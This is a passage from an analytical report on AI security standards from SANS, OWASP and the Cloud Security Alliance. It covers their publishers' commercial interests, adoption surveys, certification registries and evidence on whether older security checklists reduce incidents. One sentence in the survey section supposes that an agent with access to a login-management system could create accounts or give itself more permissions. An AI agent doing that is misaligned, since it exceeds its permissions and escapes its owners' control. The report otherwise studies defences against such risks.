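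The argument for fewer standards is much stronger for technical formats than for risk lists. Risk lists can coexist because people read them, but if there are two incompatible ways for an agent to prove its identity, a supplier has to build both or lose customers. Zenity warns that such formats may "lock in before anyone reconciles them". Agent identity is therefore a sensible first topic for MOSAIC. Zenity doubts that a government body should convene this kind of work, because NIST's consensus process takes years and agents change much faster.

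The initiatives are also unevenly spread across topics. Zenity found seven on agents but only two or three on certification and compliance, so companies have too much advice to choose from and very few ways to get independent proof that a product is secure.

### What the publishers gain

The frameworks are free to read, but most of their publishers sell something related. SANS sells courses, and the last page of its AI guidelines advertises training in industrial control systems. The Cloud Security Alliance charges $795 for training and two exam attempts for its Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate. Suppliers need an outside audit to get a Level 2 STAR listing, so a longer matrix can mean more work for auditors.

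The AI Exchange has no exam of its own, but EXIN uses it to recruit training companies. EXIN offers them more than 200 slides and a certification "designed by the founder of the standard it is built on", and tells them their revenue starts with the first group of students. EXIN's customers could easily conclude that the Exchange sets a standard, although its charter disclaims setting one.

Sponsorship raises a more direct question of influence. The OWASP AI Exchange tells potential sponsors that they can "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Volunteers can contribute without paying, so this may offer sponsors little extra. But the wording encourages companies to connect payment with influence, and OWASP should remove it if payment brings no influence.

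The GenAI Security Project ranks risks, accepts money from security vendors and runs a directory of AI security products. Vendors use its lists in their sales material. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* claims "mitigation coverage across all 10" agentic risks. Since the list has no pass criteria, almost any relevant feature could count as coverage. The shop's team should ask the vendor to demonstrate that its product stops an unauthorised refund.

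Publishers also have a reason to exaggerate their influence. The SANS Institute claims in a brochure that its faculty contributed content to the EU AI Act through its partnership with the AI Exchange. The Act became law in 2024, a year before SANS announced the partnership. SANS probably means the draft standard that supports the Act.

SANS, OWASP and CSA each have safeguards. SANS names its contributors and their employers, so readers can see that some work for vendors. Open licences let anyone copy and correct the guidelines. The AI Exchange is the main text for EXIN's exam and remains free, so candidates can study without buying a course. OWASP now gives incident records some weight in its LLM ranking. CSA uses outside auditors for Level 2, but the audited companies pay them.

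These measures make conflicts of interest easier to see but don't remove them. The advice itself is more reassuring. All four frameworks tell the shop to restrict what its assistant can reach, and the shop's own programmers can do that with a read-only account and four checks in the payment system. If vendors fully controlled the guidance, it would probably put much more emphasis on filters and monitoring products, which the shop would have to buy.

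## How far enterprises have adopted the standards

A claim that companies have adopted an AI security standard can mean any of four things: their staff know the document, they have mapped their controls to it, they have put the controls in place, or an outsider has verified them. The furniture shop's team could read both OWASP lists and link every entry to a line in the shop's security policy, and the refund tool might still pay out on any customer's order.

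Almost no published adoption figures are for a specific framework. Most survey questions are about AI security or governance in general, so a company can answer yes without having read anything from SANS, OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). The documents have clearly attracted a lot of interest, and very few companies are known to have had an outside audit based on them. The number of companies that have put the controls in place is much less certain.

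### Awareness

The 10,000 early downloads of OWASP's 2026 LLM list measure interest, as do the GenAI Security Project's 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Some of the people who downloaded the list probably work for vendors, auditors or news sites, and the count doesn't distinguish a student from a bank's head of security. It may also understate the readership, since a company can share one copy among hundreds of developers. People can join the LinkedIn group with a click, without any commitment from their employers.

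*OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an informal poll by the research and advisory company Gartner, asked 169 participants which risks on an older edition of the list concerned them most. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, and only 13% chose prompt injection, which OWASP's voters have always ranked first. The poll names all ten risks, so participants could answer without having heard of the list.

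A second poll on the same page does name frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework got 50%, CSA's MAESTRO (a method for modelling threats to AI agents) got 20%, and an OWASP guide got 10%. The poll didn't include the SANS guidelines or the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) as options. The page doesn't show the question or the number of voters, but every result is a multiple of ten, so there may have been only ten voters.

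### Mapping and assessment

The best-known figure on mapping, also from Gartner, is that only 27% of chief information security officers in a survey released in March 2025 had mapped their AI controls to established security frameworks. Lee reports it in *Own AI Securely with SANS* without giving the sample size or the wording of the question. SANS has an interest in the result because it sells training to companies that feel they are behind.

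The figure is also too old to show how companies have responded to most of the AI standards. The SANS guidelines came out that same month and the AICM four months later. Most of the 27% had probably mapped their controls to older or broader frameworks, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of adoption in late 2026.

The World Economic Forum reports on a related measure, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools, which rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The rise probably reflects a real change, but an assessment can be anything from a short form to weeks of simulated attacks, and a company can still use a tool after finding a serious weakness in it.

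Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey report that Google commissioned and CSA released on 17 December, calls AI governance "the strongest predictor of AI readiness". Organisations with mature governance programmes report more confidence and train more of their staff, but this is a correlation, and company size and budget could explain all three. CSA also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells assurance for AI governance. The survey also found that most organisations are still unsure whether they can secure their AI systems, and that they blame skills gaps and a poor understanding of the new risks.

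### What companies say they have in place

The *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) has more detail on the controls themselves. Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 security and IT professionals for it in early 2026, with support from Netskope, a security vendor. One question was "How are your AI security policies primarily enforced?"

| Main method of enforcement | Share |
|---|---|
| Written rules that rely on employees' compliance | 31% |
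| Real-time blocking at a gateway or proxy ("inline") | 23% |
| Scanning and repair after the event | 20% |
| Controls on the employee's device | 15% |
| No policies, or no enforcement | 11% |

The share of organisations with some enforcement "at the point of action" is probably well above the 23% the report gives. The question asked for the primary method, and the answers add up to 100%, so a company that blocks some uploads in real time but relies mainly on written rules appears only in the first row. Controls on a device can also stop an action before it happens.

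Much of the survey is about employees' use of AI tools, such as pasting a confidential file into a chatbot, while OWASP's LLM list is for people who build applications. A company could block every risky upload and still sell an assistant with far too many permissions.

The survey's questions about agents relate more directly to what the newer standards recommend. 9% of respondents said they could block a risky action by an agent before it happened, which the guardian program in the Agent Control Standard is meant to do. Another 24% could block some actions, 35% would discover the action in their logs, and 32% could not see what their agents do. Only 8% had policies for the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

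Cybersecurity Insiders summarises the first of these results by saying that 91% of respondents can't reliably stop an agent. The 91% seems to include companies with little need to stop one, because 34% of respondents only experiment with agents and 10% prohibit them.

The survey also found that 71% of organisations let AI tools change data in at least one internal system. Such access alone isn't excessive agency, since an assistant that books meetings has to write to a calendar. It is more worrying that 8% let AI tools change the system that manages employees' logins, because an agent with that access could create new accounts or give itself more permissions.

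### What cloud systems show

Orca Security's *State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data that the company's cloud security platform collected from more than 1,200 organisations between April and June 2026. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on respondents knowing what their company does and being willing to admit it. The sample isn't random, because all of these organisations use Orca's product, and they may be more careful than average since they pay for security monitoring.

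Orca found that 57.1% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, had not configured its guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Some of these organisations may use another company's filter or have written their own, so the figure doesn't show how many have no filter.

Orca Security's data may also describe a small group of organisations. Orca counts 786 Bedrock agents and an average of roughly 15 per organisation that uses Bedrock, which implies about 52 organisations. The same calculation for Bedrock's document collections (879 in total, 21 on average) gives about 42. The results differ, so Orca probably used different groups for different figures, but both are far below 1,200.

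The comparison with Orca's 2024 report is more informative. SageMaker, in the last two rows, is Amazon's service for building and training models.

| Weakness | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI users with a key in an insecure location | 20% | 28.4% |
| Anthropic users with a key in an insecure location | 13% | 40% |
| Hugging Face users with a key in an insecure location | 35% | 24.9% |
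| SageMaker users with root access (full control of the machine) switched on | 98% | 75.8% |
| SageMaker users without the safer method of giving a machine its credentials | 77% | 47.9% |

Two of the five got worse, and both are an old kind of mistake. Companies have known for decades not to leave passwords where others can find them, and an AI key is much like a password. Fixing this doesn't require a new AI standard. The improvements are also hard to credit to a standard, because a company's settings can improve when the cloud provider changes a default or an engineer starts a new project from a better template.

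Orca argues that few organisations have adopted tools such as Bedrock's guardrails and OWASP's two Top 10 lists as quickly as they deploy agents. Its data can support this claim for the guardrails but not for the lists, because cloud account data doesn't show whether developers have read them.

Orca also cites a 2026 SANS survey on identity threats, in which 74% of organisations used AI agents that need credentials and 92% did not replace machine credentials within 90 days. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard requires a defined schedule for replacing them. A company that replaces its agents' credentials every six months would be among the 92% and could still meet that requirement. A low figure for good practice therefore does not necessarily mean low compliance with a particular standard.

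### How vendors present the gap

Security vendors sponsor or publish much of this research, and they benefit when companies believe they are unprotected. Their data can still be sound, but their headlines often overstate the findings.

Cybersecurity Insiders reports a "66-point" gap between the 73% of organisations that deploy AI tools and the 7% that govern them in real time. The answer chosen by the 7% described their governance as advanced and "proactive" but did not mention real time. In the question on enforcement, 23% said real-time blocking was their main method, and using that figure would reduce the gap to 50 points.

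The report also has the headline "More Budget, Less Confidence", but at least 36% of respondents felt more confident than a year earlier, while 29% felt less confident. The 90% described as having increased their budgets this year were answering a question about the next 12 months.

Orca Security found that 87% to 98% of organisations, depending on the cloud service, haven't set up their own encryption keys. It describes encryption as "effectively absent across all clouds" on this basis, but the cloud provider still encrypts these organisations' data by default. Managing its own keys gives a company more control, and a regulator or customer may require it.

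Orca's claim that 80% of SageMaker users run with all five insecure defaults is also hard to reconcile with its own table. If root access is one of the five, no more than 75.8% could have all of them.

Orca also reports that companies have left 99.9% of fixable alerts about AI software packages unpatched. Security tools normally close an alert once somebody installs the fix, so if Orca counted only open alerts, the result would be close to 100% however quickly its customers worked.

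The gap is still real, and the exposed keys and missing agent controls are serious problems even on a cautious reading. But a company that wants to compare itself with others should look at the answers to individual questions, not the headline totals.

### Outside verification

The public record of verification covers only companies that choose to publish their results. At the launch of STAR for AI in October 2025, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk as companies that had already posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in its registry. Andesite (2025), which sells AI for security operations, later announced that it was the third company in the world to reach Level 2, after Microsoft and Zendesk. The announcement is dated 28 January 2025, almost ten months before Level 2 existed, so the year should presumably be 2026. Oracle has also announced a Level 2 certification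 for its cloud applications.

Smaller companies mostly appear at Level 1, where they assess themselves. Breakout Learning calls its listing a milestone and says it is one of the first companies in its sector to complete the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Responsible AI Solutions Pte. Ltd* (2026) shows a self-assessment by a start-up in Singapore.

| Company | Entry | Date |
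|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | October 2025 |
| Sierra | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | By October 2025 |
| OneShield | Level 1 | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Level 2 | November 2025 |
| Zendesk | Level 2 | November 2025 |
| Andesite | Level 2 | Probably January 2026 |
| Responsible AI Solutions | Self-assessment | August 2026 |
| Breakout Learning | Level 1 | Undated |
| Oracle | Level 2 | Undated |

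The true number of entries is certainly higher than these nine. A full count would also depend on what to include. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) puts the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2", but the listing dates from a month before STAR for AI Level 2 opened. Anthropic would therefore belong in a count based on headings but might not belong in a count of STAR for AI designations.

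Level 2 entries from before November 2026 provide less assurance than buyers may expect, because the rules did not yet require an outside audit of the AICM controls. Andesite still writes that its certification confirms it has "implemented and operationalized" global standards for responsible AI.

The whole STAR registry, which also covers cloud services, is far larger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* page gave a total of more than 3,400 assessments in February 2026. CSA's home page gives a lower figure of more than 2,500 entries, probably because one entry can contain several assessments. If Andesite was right about being third, fewer than one in a thousand of the registry's assessments in early 2026 were for STAR for AI Level 2.

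The older programme also started slowly. CSA launched it in 2011, and the registry reached 1,000 entries only in September 2020, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* (2020). It reached 1,500 just 14 months later, according to CSA's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Notable Landmark* (2021). The small number of AI entries after one year therefore does not show that the programme has failed, but a buyer who accepted only suppliers with Level 2 would have had very little choice in early 2026.

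*Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, criticises the absence of companies that sell security products for AI agents. It argues that buyers should be able to judge these vendors by the standards the vendors claim to enforce. The Singapore start-up, which monitors AI systems while they run, has since joined, but one self-assessment hardly answers the criticism.

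Even less data is available on how many organizations hold the other certificates. Many separate bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a worldwide total is hard to establish. Clario, a supplier to clinical trials, reports that by January 2026 the auditor Schellman had certified fewer than 15 companies to ISO/IEC 42001 together with the ISO standards for information security and privacy. That figure covers one auditor and one combination of certificates, so the total number of ISO/IEC 42001 holders must be higher. Individual AIUC-1 holders such as ElevenLabs and BlackLine have announced their certification, but CSA gave no number of holders when it added the AIUC-1 mark to its registry in June 2026.

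### What drives uptake

Customers' questionnaires are probably the strongest influence on suppliers. Qvalia, a software company, tells customers that its STAR listing for cloud security means "one less custom questionnaire". The listing covers 283 controls, and anyone can download the answers. STAR for AI offers suppliers the same way to reduce the number of custom questionnaires they answer about AI.

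The Cloud Security Alliance says that AI risk has become part of procurement, and Security Boulevard writes that procurement teams use the alliance's registry, but neither gives figures. Most of the evidence comes from sellers, who publicise their listings because they expect buyers to care. Tenders or contracts that require a STAR for AI listing would be much better evidence of demand.

Auditors can make certification cheaper. Many suppliers already pay for a yearly security audit, and under the new Level 2 routes that Catugal describes, their auditor can offer to add the AI controls to it. Auditors also earn more from a larger audit, so they have a reason to suggest it. The routes are only weeks old, so it is too soon to tell whether they will increase the number of certified companies.

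The evidence that insurers encourage adoption comes largely from AIUC, which requires companies to hold its own certificate, AIUC-1, to get its insurance. This gives companies a reason to get certified, but it is little evidence of what insurers do in general. The evidence would be stronger if ordinary cyber insurers asked about AI controls in their application forms, or charged less to companies that have them.

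In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 52% of respondents said that regulation forces change and 47% said that a breach does. These are opinions rather than evidence of why organisations changed. So far, law has had little direct effect on which framework organisations choose. The European draft standard for the AI Act is still unfinished, and the Act doesn't require anyone to use the AICM or an OWASP list.

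Orca Security found that 19.1% of organisations with cloud AI services run some of them in EU regions, and warns that insecure settings are now "regulatory realities". The warning is too broad. Orca's US example, a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing. A missing guardrail could contribute to a violation, but Orca doesn't explain how most of the settings it measured would break that law.

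Commercial pressure often works against adoption too. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 34% of respondents said the biggest barrier to securing AI was pressure from the business to adopt it faster than security can follow. Another 25% named a lack of skills, 21% named old tools that can't interpret AI threats, and only 14% named the budget. A free control catalogue helps least with pressure from the business. The furniture shop's team may know which four checks the payment system needs and still have a manager who wants the assistant to go live before anyone has written them.

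## Whether older security checklists reduced incidents

AI security standards are too new for anyone to have tracked their adopters over several years. Researchers, governments and insurers have studied whether companies that follow older checklists suffer fewer attacks. The evidence mostly favours basic security controls. It is weaker for certificates, since a company can pass an assessment without working controls, or have good controls and never apply for a certificate.

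### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common internet attacks that take little skill. The scheme has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, an outside body reviews an organisation's answers about its own controls. An assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus.

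The best-known evidence for the Cyber Essentials scheme comes from insurance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister cited this figure as proof that the scheme works.

Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions, because a company has to report a specific event to its insurer. But the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, and there appear to be no published counts of the policies or claims behind it. An earlier figure, 80% fewer claims in 2022, came from comparing certified and uncertified organisations that had the same policy, which does not rule out other differences between them. The free policy is open only to organisations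 with a turnover under £20 million, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

The government published an independent evaluation on the day of the speech. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may be reluctant to disclose them. The results are therefore mostly opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls protect them against common threats.

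Of the users who answered a question about incidents, only 8% had noticed fewer since they began using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, while 35% had noticed no reduction and 57% couldn't tell. The minister nevertheless told the audience that organisations which require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation gives little support to this claim, though the government may have had other evidence.

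### Three ways to get the wrong answer

Comparing companies that follow a checklist with companies that don't can make a useless checklist look good or a useful one look bad. This invented example shows each type of bias separately, using 500 companies that follow a checklist and 500 that don't.

| Bias | Firms | Incidents with the checklist | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Careful | 24 of 400 (6%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
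| Selection | Careless | 24 of 100 (24%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Selection | **All** | **48 of 500 (10%)** | **85 of 500 (17%)** |
| Exposure | Large | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Exposure | Small | 4 of 100 (4%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| Exposure | **All** | **84 of 500 (17%)** | **72 of 500 (14%)** |
| Detection | All, incidents that happened | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Detection | **All, incidents that firms noticed** | **40 of 500 (8%)** | **30 of 500 (6%)** |

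*Selection bias* arises when careful firms are more likely to choose the checklist. In this case, the checklist slightly harms both careful and careless firms, perhaps because the paperwork takes staff away from more useful work. But most of the firms that follow it are careful, so they have 44% fewer incidents in total than firms that don't, and an insurer who saw only the totals would recommend it.

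Something similar could explain part of the 92%. Cyber Essentials users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have put the controls in place without the certificate. Average scores for the five groups ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait Consulting warns that the users may be overrating themselves. Still, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and such a small group is unlikely to be typical. The best organisations to study would be the 35% of users who first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, since they did not choose the scheme out of caution.

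*Exposure bias* works in the opposite direction. In the second case, the checklist halves every firm's risk, but large firms attract more attacks and are more likely to adopt it, so the firms that follow it have more incidents overall. In practice, Cyber Essentials has certified 31% of large UK businesses and only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. A researcher can reduce this bias by comparing adopters with non-adopters of similar size.

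*Detection bias* arises because a firm can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose the checklist again halves the number of incidents but also requires better monitoring, so that firms with the checklist notice 80% of their incidents and the others notice 30%. Firms with the checklist then report more incidents despite having fewer, and the checklist seems to cause incidents. Among Cyber Essentials users, 64% say certification helps them recognise a common attack. Insurance claims probably suffer less from this bias than surveys do, because a company will almost certainly notice that it has lost access to all its files, though it may never notice that someone has copied them.

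### Testing the controls against known flaws

Researchers can avoid all three biases by assessing what the controls would stop instead of counting incidents. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, used a random sample of 200 software vulnerabilities from a public database. The team examined the systems of four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific service, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers then independently judged whether the Cyber Essentials controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each vulnerability that applied.

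Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls fully stopped 95 of these (69%), partly stopped 40 (29%) and failed against two. Security updates contributed most, but in 38 of the 40 partly stopped cases, the firm remained exposed until a supplier released a fix.

Citing a 2015 report on the same research, Pye Tait Consulting says the controls mitigate 99% of internet vulnerabilities. That figure appears to include vulnerabilities that were only partly stopped, since 135 of 137 is 98.5%. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) gives the 2015 result as 131 of 200, or 66%. The lower figures are a better guide to how often the controls are enough on their own.

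Even 69% is probably too high for an ordinary firm, because Such and colleagues assumed almost perfect implementation. They also left out insiders, phishing and attackers who target a particular company. They counted every vulnerability equally, however often criminals exploit it, so stopping 69% of vulnerabilities could prevent many more or many fewer than 69% of attacks.

The test still makes it hard to credit the controls alone with a 92% fall in claims, because they would have to work nearly perfectly, even against kinds of attack they barely address. Organisations have also suffered serious compromises while certified, according to *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde dissertation.

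### Which answers predict fewer claims

Insurers have data on individual controls as well as certificates. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims include notices of events that caused no insured loss. For each question, it divided the claim rate of companies that answered no by the rate of those that answered yes, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

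| Control | Ratio | Companies with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings and restore them if they change | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
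| Multifactor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 | Not given |
| Multifactor authentication for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | Not given |

Marsh McLennan's data is too thin to support its conclusion that hardening, or enforcing secure settings, is the most effective control "by a wide margin". Only 4% of companies lacked the control, and Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* describes the sample only as "hundreds of responses". If there were 500 companies, only 20 lacked it. Marsh reports that the claim rate was 5.58 times as high among companies without hardening as among those with it. Given the overall claim rate of 9.6%, that means about nine of the 20 had a claim. If four of those nine had not had a claim, the ratio would have been about 3.

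The two results on fixing flaws suggest selection bias. A company that fixes high-severity flaws within a week almost certainly fixes the more dangerous critical ones as quickly. Yet the target for high-severity flaws is associated with a larger difference in claims than the target for critical flaws. A plausible reason is that only a well-staffed security team would set such a target, and the team's other work also prevents claims.

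Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code, shows the opposite problem. Companies that required it for administrators had about 18% more claims than those that didn't, a ratio of 0.85, which Marsh McLennan treats as no discernible effect. The requirement is very unlikely to help attackers, so exposure bias is a better explanation, or companies may have added the control after an attack. Companies that required multifactor authentication in all three situations covered by the questionnaire did better, with a ratio of 1.44 compared with companies that had not implemented these controls.

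Companies also have a reason to give favourable answers, because insurers use them to decide whom to cover and at what price. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, and the report has no margins of error. Its results can help identify which controls deserve further study, but can't be used to rank them reliably.

### Israeli firms and a government directive

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to correct for these biases. It uses a compulsory survey by Israel's statistics bureau and covers 993 firms that knew of a set of government security guidelines from 2017. Firms reported which of 20 controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. On average, they had 15 of the controls, and 46% had handled an attack.

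In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, partly because many firms buy security after an attack. Gandal and colleagues cite a study that similarly linked security investment to more breaches in US hospitals. Another study found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have one later.

To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes how many controls a firm has, but affects its incidents only through those controls. They chose whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidelines, which came out long before the incidents in the survey. The basic calculation takes only a few numbers:

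| | Fully implemented the guidelines | Partly or not at all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 384 | 609 | |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | +1.1 |
| Firms that handled an attack | 42% | 49% | −7 points |

If the extra controls caused the whole difference in incidents, each control lowered the chance of an incident by about six percentage points (7 ÷ 1.1). The full analysis also accounts for firm size, industry and use of online services. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services, the estimated probability of an incident falls from 81% with 13 controls to 58% with 18. For the riskiest firms, which also sell online, it falls from 80% to 42% with the adoption of six basic controls: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption.

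This is the best evidence that controls reduce incidents, but it holds only if the guidelines affect incidents solely through the controls and if implementing them isn't linked to anything else that prevents incidents. A firm that fully implements a government document of more than 140 pages may also have attentive managers and well-trained staff. If those people prevent attacks in ways that the 20 questions don't cover, the calculated effect of the controls will include attacks that the staff and managers prevented. The seven-point difference is also small for a sample of this size, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

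The survey's definition of an incident also includes failed attacks that the security team had to handle. An attack that a filter blocks automatically may not need handling, so some of the improvement could be a lighter workload rather than fewer successful attacks. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, so Gandal and colleagues could not test whether controls reduce harm.

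### Payment-card certificates that missed serious flaws

All of these studies depend on companies having the controls they claim to have. The payment-card industry tries to verify this through PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle card data. Online shops need a security scan from an approved company every quarter, but usually only the larger ones need an on-site audit.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 types of security flaw, 29 of which a remote scanner should be able to find. They bought scans from six services, priced from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. None of the approved scanning companies found the SQL injection flaws.

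Rahaman and colleagues also ran a light scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This shows poor compliance with a compulsory standard, but it doesn't show how many of the sites had passed an official scan. The researchers also didn't assess on-site audits, which may be much better.

Unreliable certificates make it harder to tell whether controls work. Suppose a set of controls halves a shop's risk, but only half of the certified shops have them. The certified shops would have only 25% fewer incidents than shops without the controls. A study that compared certificates with incidents would underestimate the effect of the controls, although customers could correctly judge from it how little to rely on a certificate.

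Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* seems to strongly support PCI DSS. Verizon's investigators examined organisations after breaches of card data and never found one fully compliant. The report's other figures imply that about 55% of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016 passed an interim check, so if compliance made no difference, some of the breached organisations should have been compliant too.

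Investigators examine a company much more thoroughly after a breach, and the attack shows them where to look. Many companies that passed a routine check might fail such an investigation. The US retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, two months before a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. An investigator could later find that Target had broken the rules, but before the breach its customers could rely only on the certificate.

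### Problems that remain after full compliance

Better auditing would not solve the problem if the standard is faulty. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US standards line by line, looking for what could go wrong in an organisation that followed each one exactly. They found 148 problems and asked four experts who worked with the standards to check 49 of them, including most of the serious ones.

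| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS, for payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6, for power grids | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Some of the problems are missing requirements. The tax standard lets technicians restore a backup without checking it, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. PCI DSS requires companies to correct flaws found in a penetration test but sets no deadline, and an assessor told the researchers that companies often delay the work until just before the next inspection.

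Other rules reward the wrong behaviour. PCI DSS has extra checks for companies that use automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, so a company can make its audit easier by not using it. The power-grid expert also criticised fines for self-reported violations, because such fines discourage companies from looking for weaknesses.

Stevens and colleagues counted flaws in documents, not attacks. They also did not compare organisations that follow a standard with those that follow none, and a company that follows a flawed standard may still be much safer than one that follows none. The expert on the power-grid standard confirmed only one of nine problems, partly because other standards in the same series cover some of the gaps. New York City's experts rejected one problem because the city encrypts entire tax records, which is more than the standard requires.

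Organisations add their own measures to a standard often enough that *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, is devoted to the practice. These additions make a standard's effect harder to measure, because when such an organisation has few incidents, its record doesn't show whether the standard or the added measures were responsible.

### Which features went with fewer incidents

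The best-supported conclusion is that basic controls, taken together, reduce incidents. The vulnerability test, the insurance data and the Israeli survey all support it, and because their weaknesses differ, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The evidence for particular controls is weaker. The vulnerability test and the insurance data both support prompt updates and secure settings, but Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual controls. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The estimated reduction of about half for the riskiest Israeli firms is more credible than the 92% for Cyber Essentials, but it comes from one survey in one country.

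There is no good evidence that a short list works better than a long one. In the Israeli survey, firms with 18 controls did better than similar firms with 13. The practical argument for a short list is that five groups of controls, as in Cyber Essentials, are easier to implement almost perfectly than several hundred separate requirements. The finding that the Cyber Essentials controls stopped most vulnerabilities assumed that level of implementation.

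The evidence for specific wording is indirect, because none of these studies compares incident rates under specific and vague versions of the same requirement. Companies that required multifactor authentication everywhere the questionnaire asked about had fewer claims, and a standard that only recommends it "where appropriate" would let companies do much less. The missing deadline in PCI DSS also led to delays that a specific rule could have prevented.

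Verification matters because a control that exists only on paper can't stop an attack. The payment-card scans show that weak verification lets serious flaws through, but not how much stricter checks would reduce incidents. The Cyber Essentials insurer could help measure that effect by publishing separate claim rates for the two levels of the scheme. In early 2024, 9,905 of the 31,294 certified organisations also held the Plus certificate, which requires independent testing. Careful organisations may be more likely to choose Plus, so the government could get better evidence by offering free Plus assessments to randomly selected applicants and comparing their later claims with those of the applicants who were not selected.

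## Whether AI security controls reduce incidents

No published study appears to compare incident rates between organisations that follow an AI security framework, such as the SANS guidelines, the OWASP lists or the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), and similar organisations that don't. Gandal and colleagues did a study of this kind on Israel's government guidelines. OWASP's incident records can't replace such a study because they don't show which controls the affected organisations had.

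Inconsistent definitions of "incident" also make such a study difficult. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's AI Act counts a "serious incident" only if harm has occurred. A company that finds a dangerous flaw and fixes it in time could have one incident by the first definition and none by the second.

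Without a study, the case for the controls depends on indirect evidence, which is much better for some controls than for others. The lack of a study doesn't show that the controls fail.

### What surveys of breached companies can show

Each year the Ponemon Institute studies data breaches, and IBM, which sells security products, publishes the results. The 2025 study covers 600 organisations. According to IBM (2025), 13% of them had a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those (about 76 of 78) lacked AI access controls.

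The 97% figure is weak evidence that access controls work unless we also know what share of companies without an AI breach lacked them. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 companies have an AI breach, and 97 of those 100 lack access controls. Only the share of the other 9,900 companies that lack the controls varies.

| Other companies without the controls | Breach rate without the controls | Breach rate with the controls |
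|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 of 5,047 (1.9%) | 3 of 4,953 (0.06%) |
| 97% | 97 of 9,700 (1.0%) | 3 of 300 (1.0%) |
| 99% | 97 of 9,898 (1.0%) | 3 of 102 (2.9%) |

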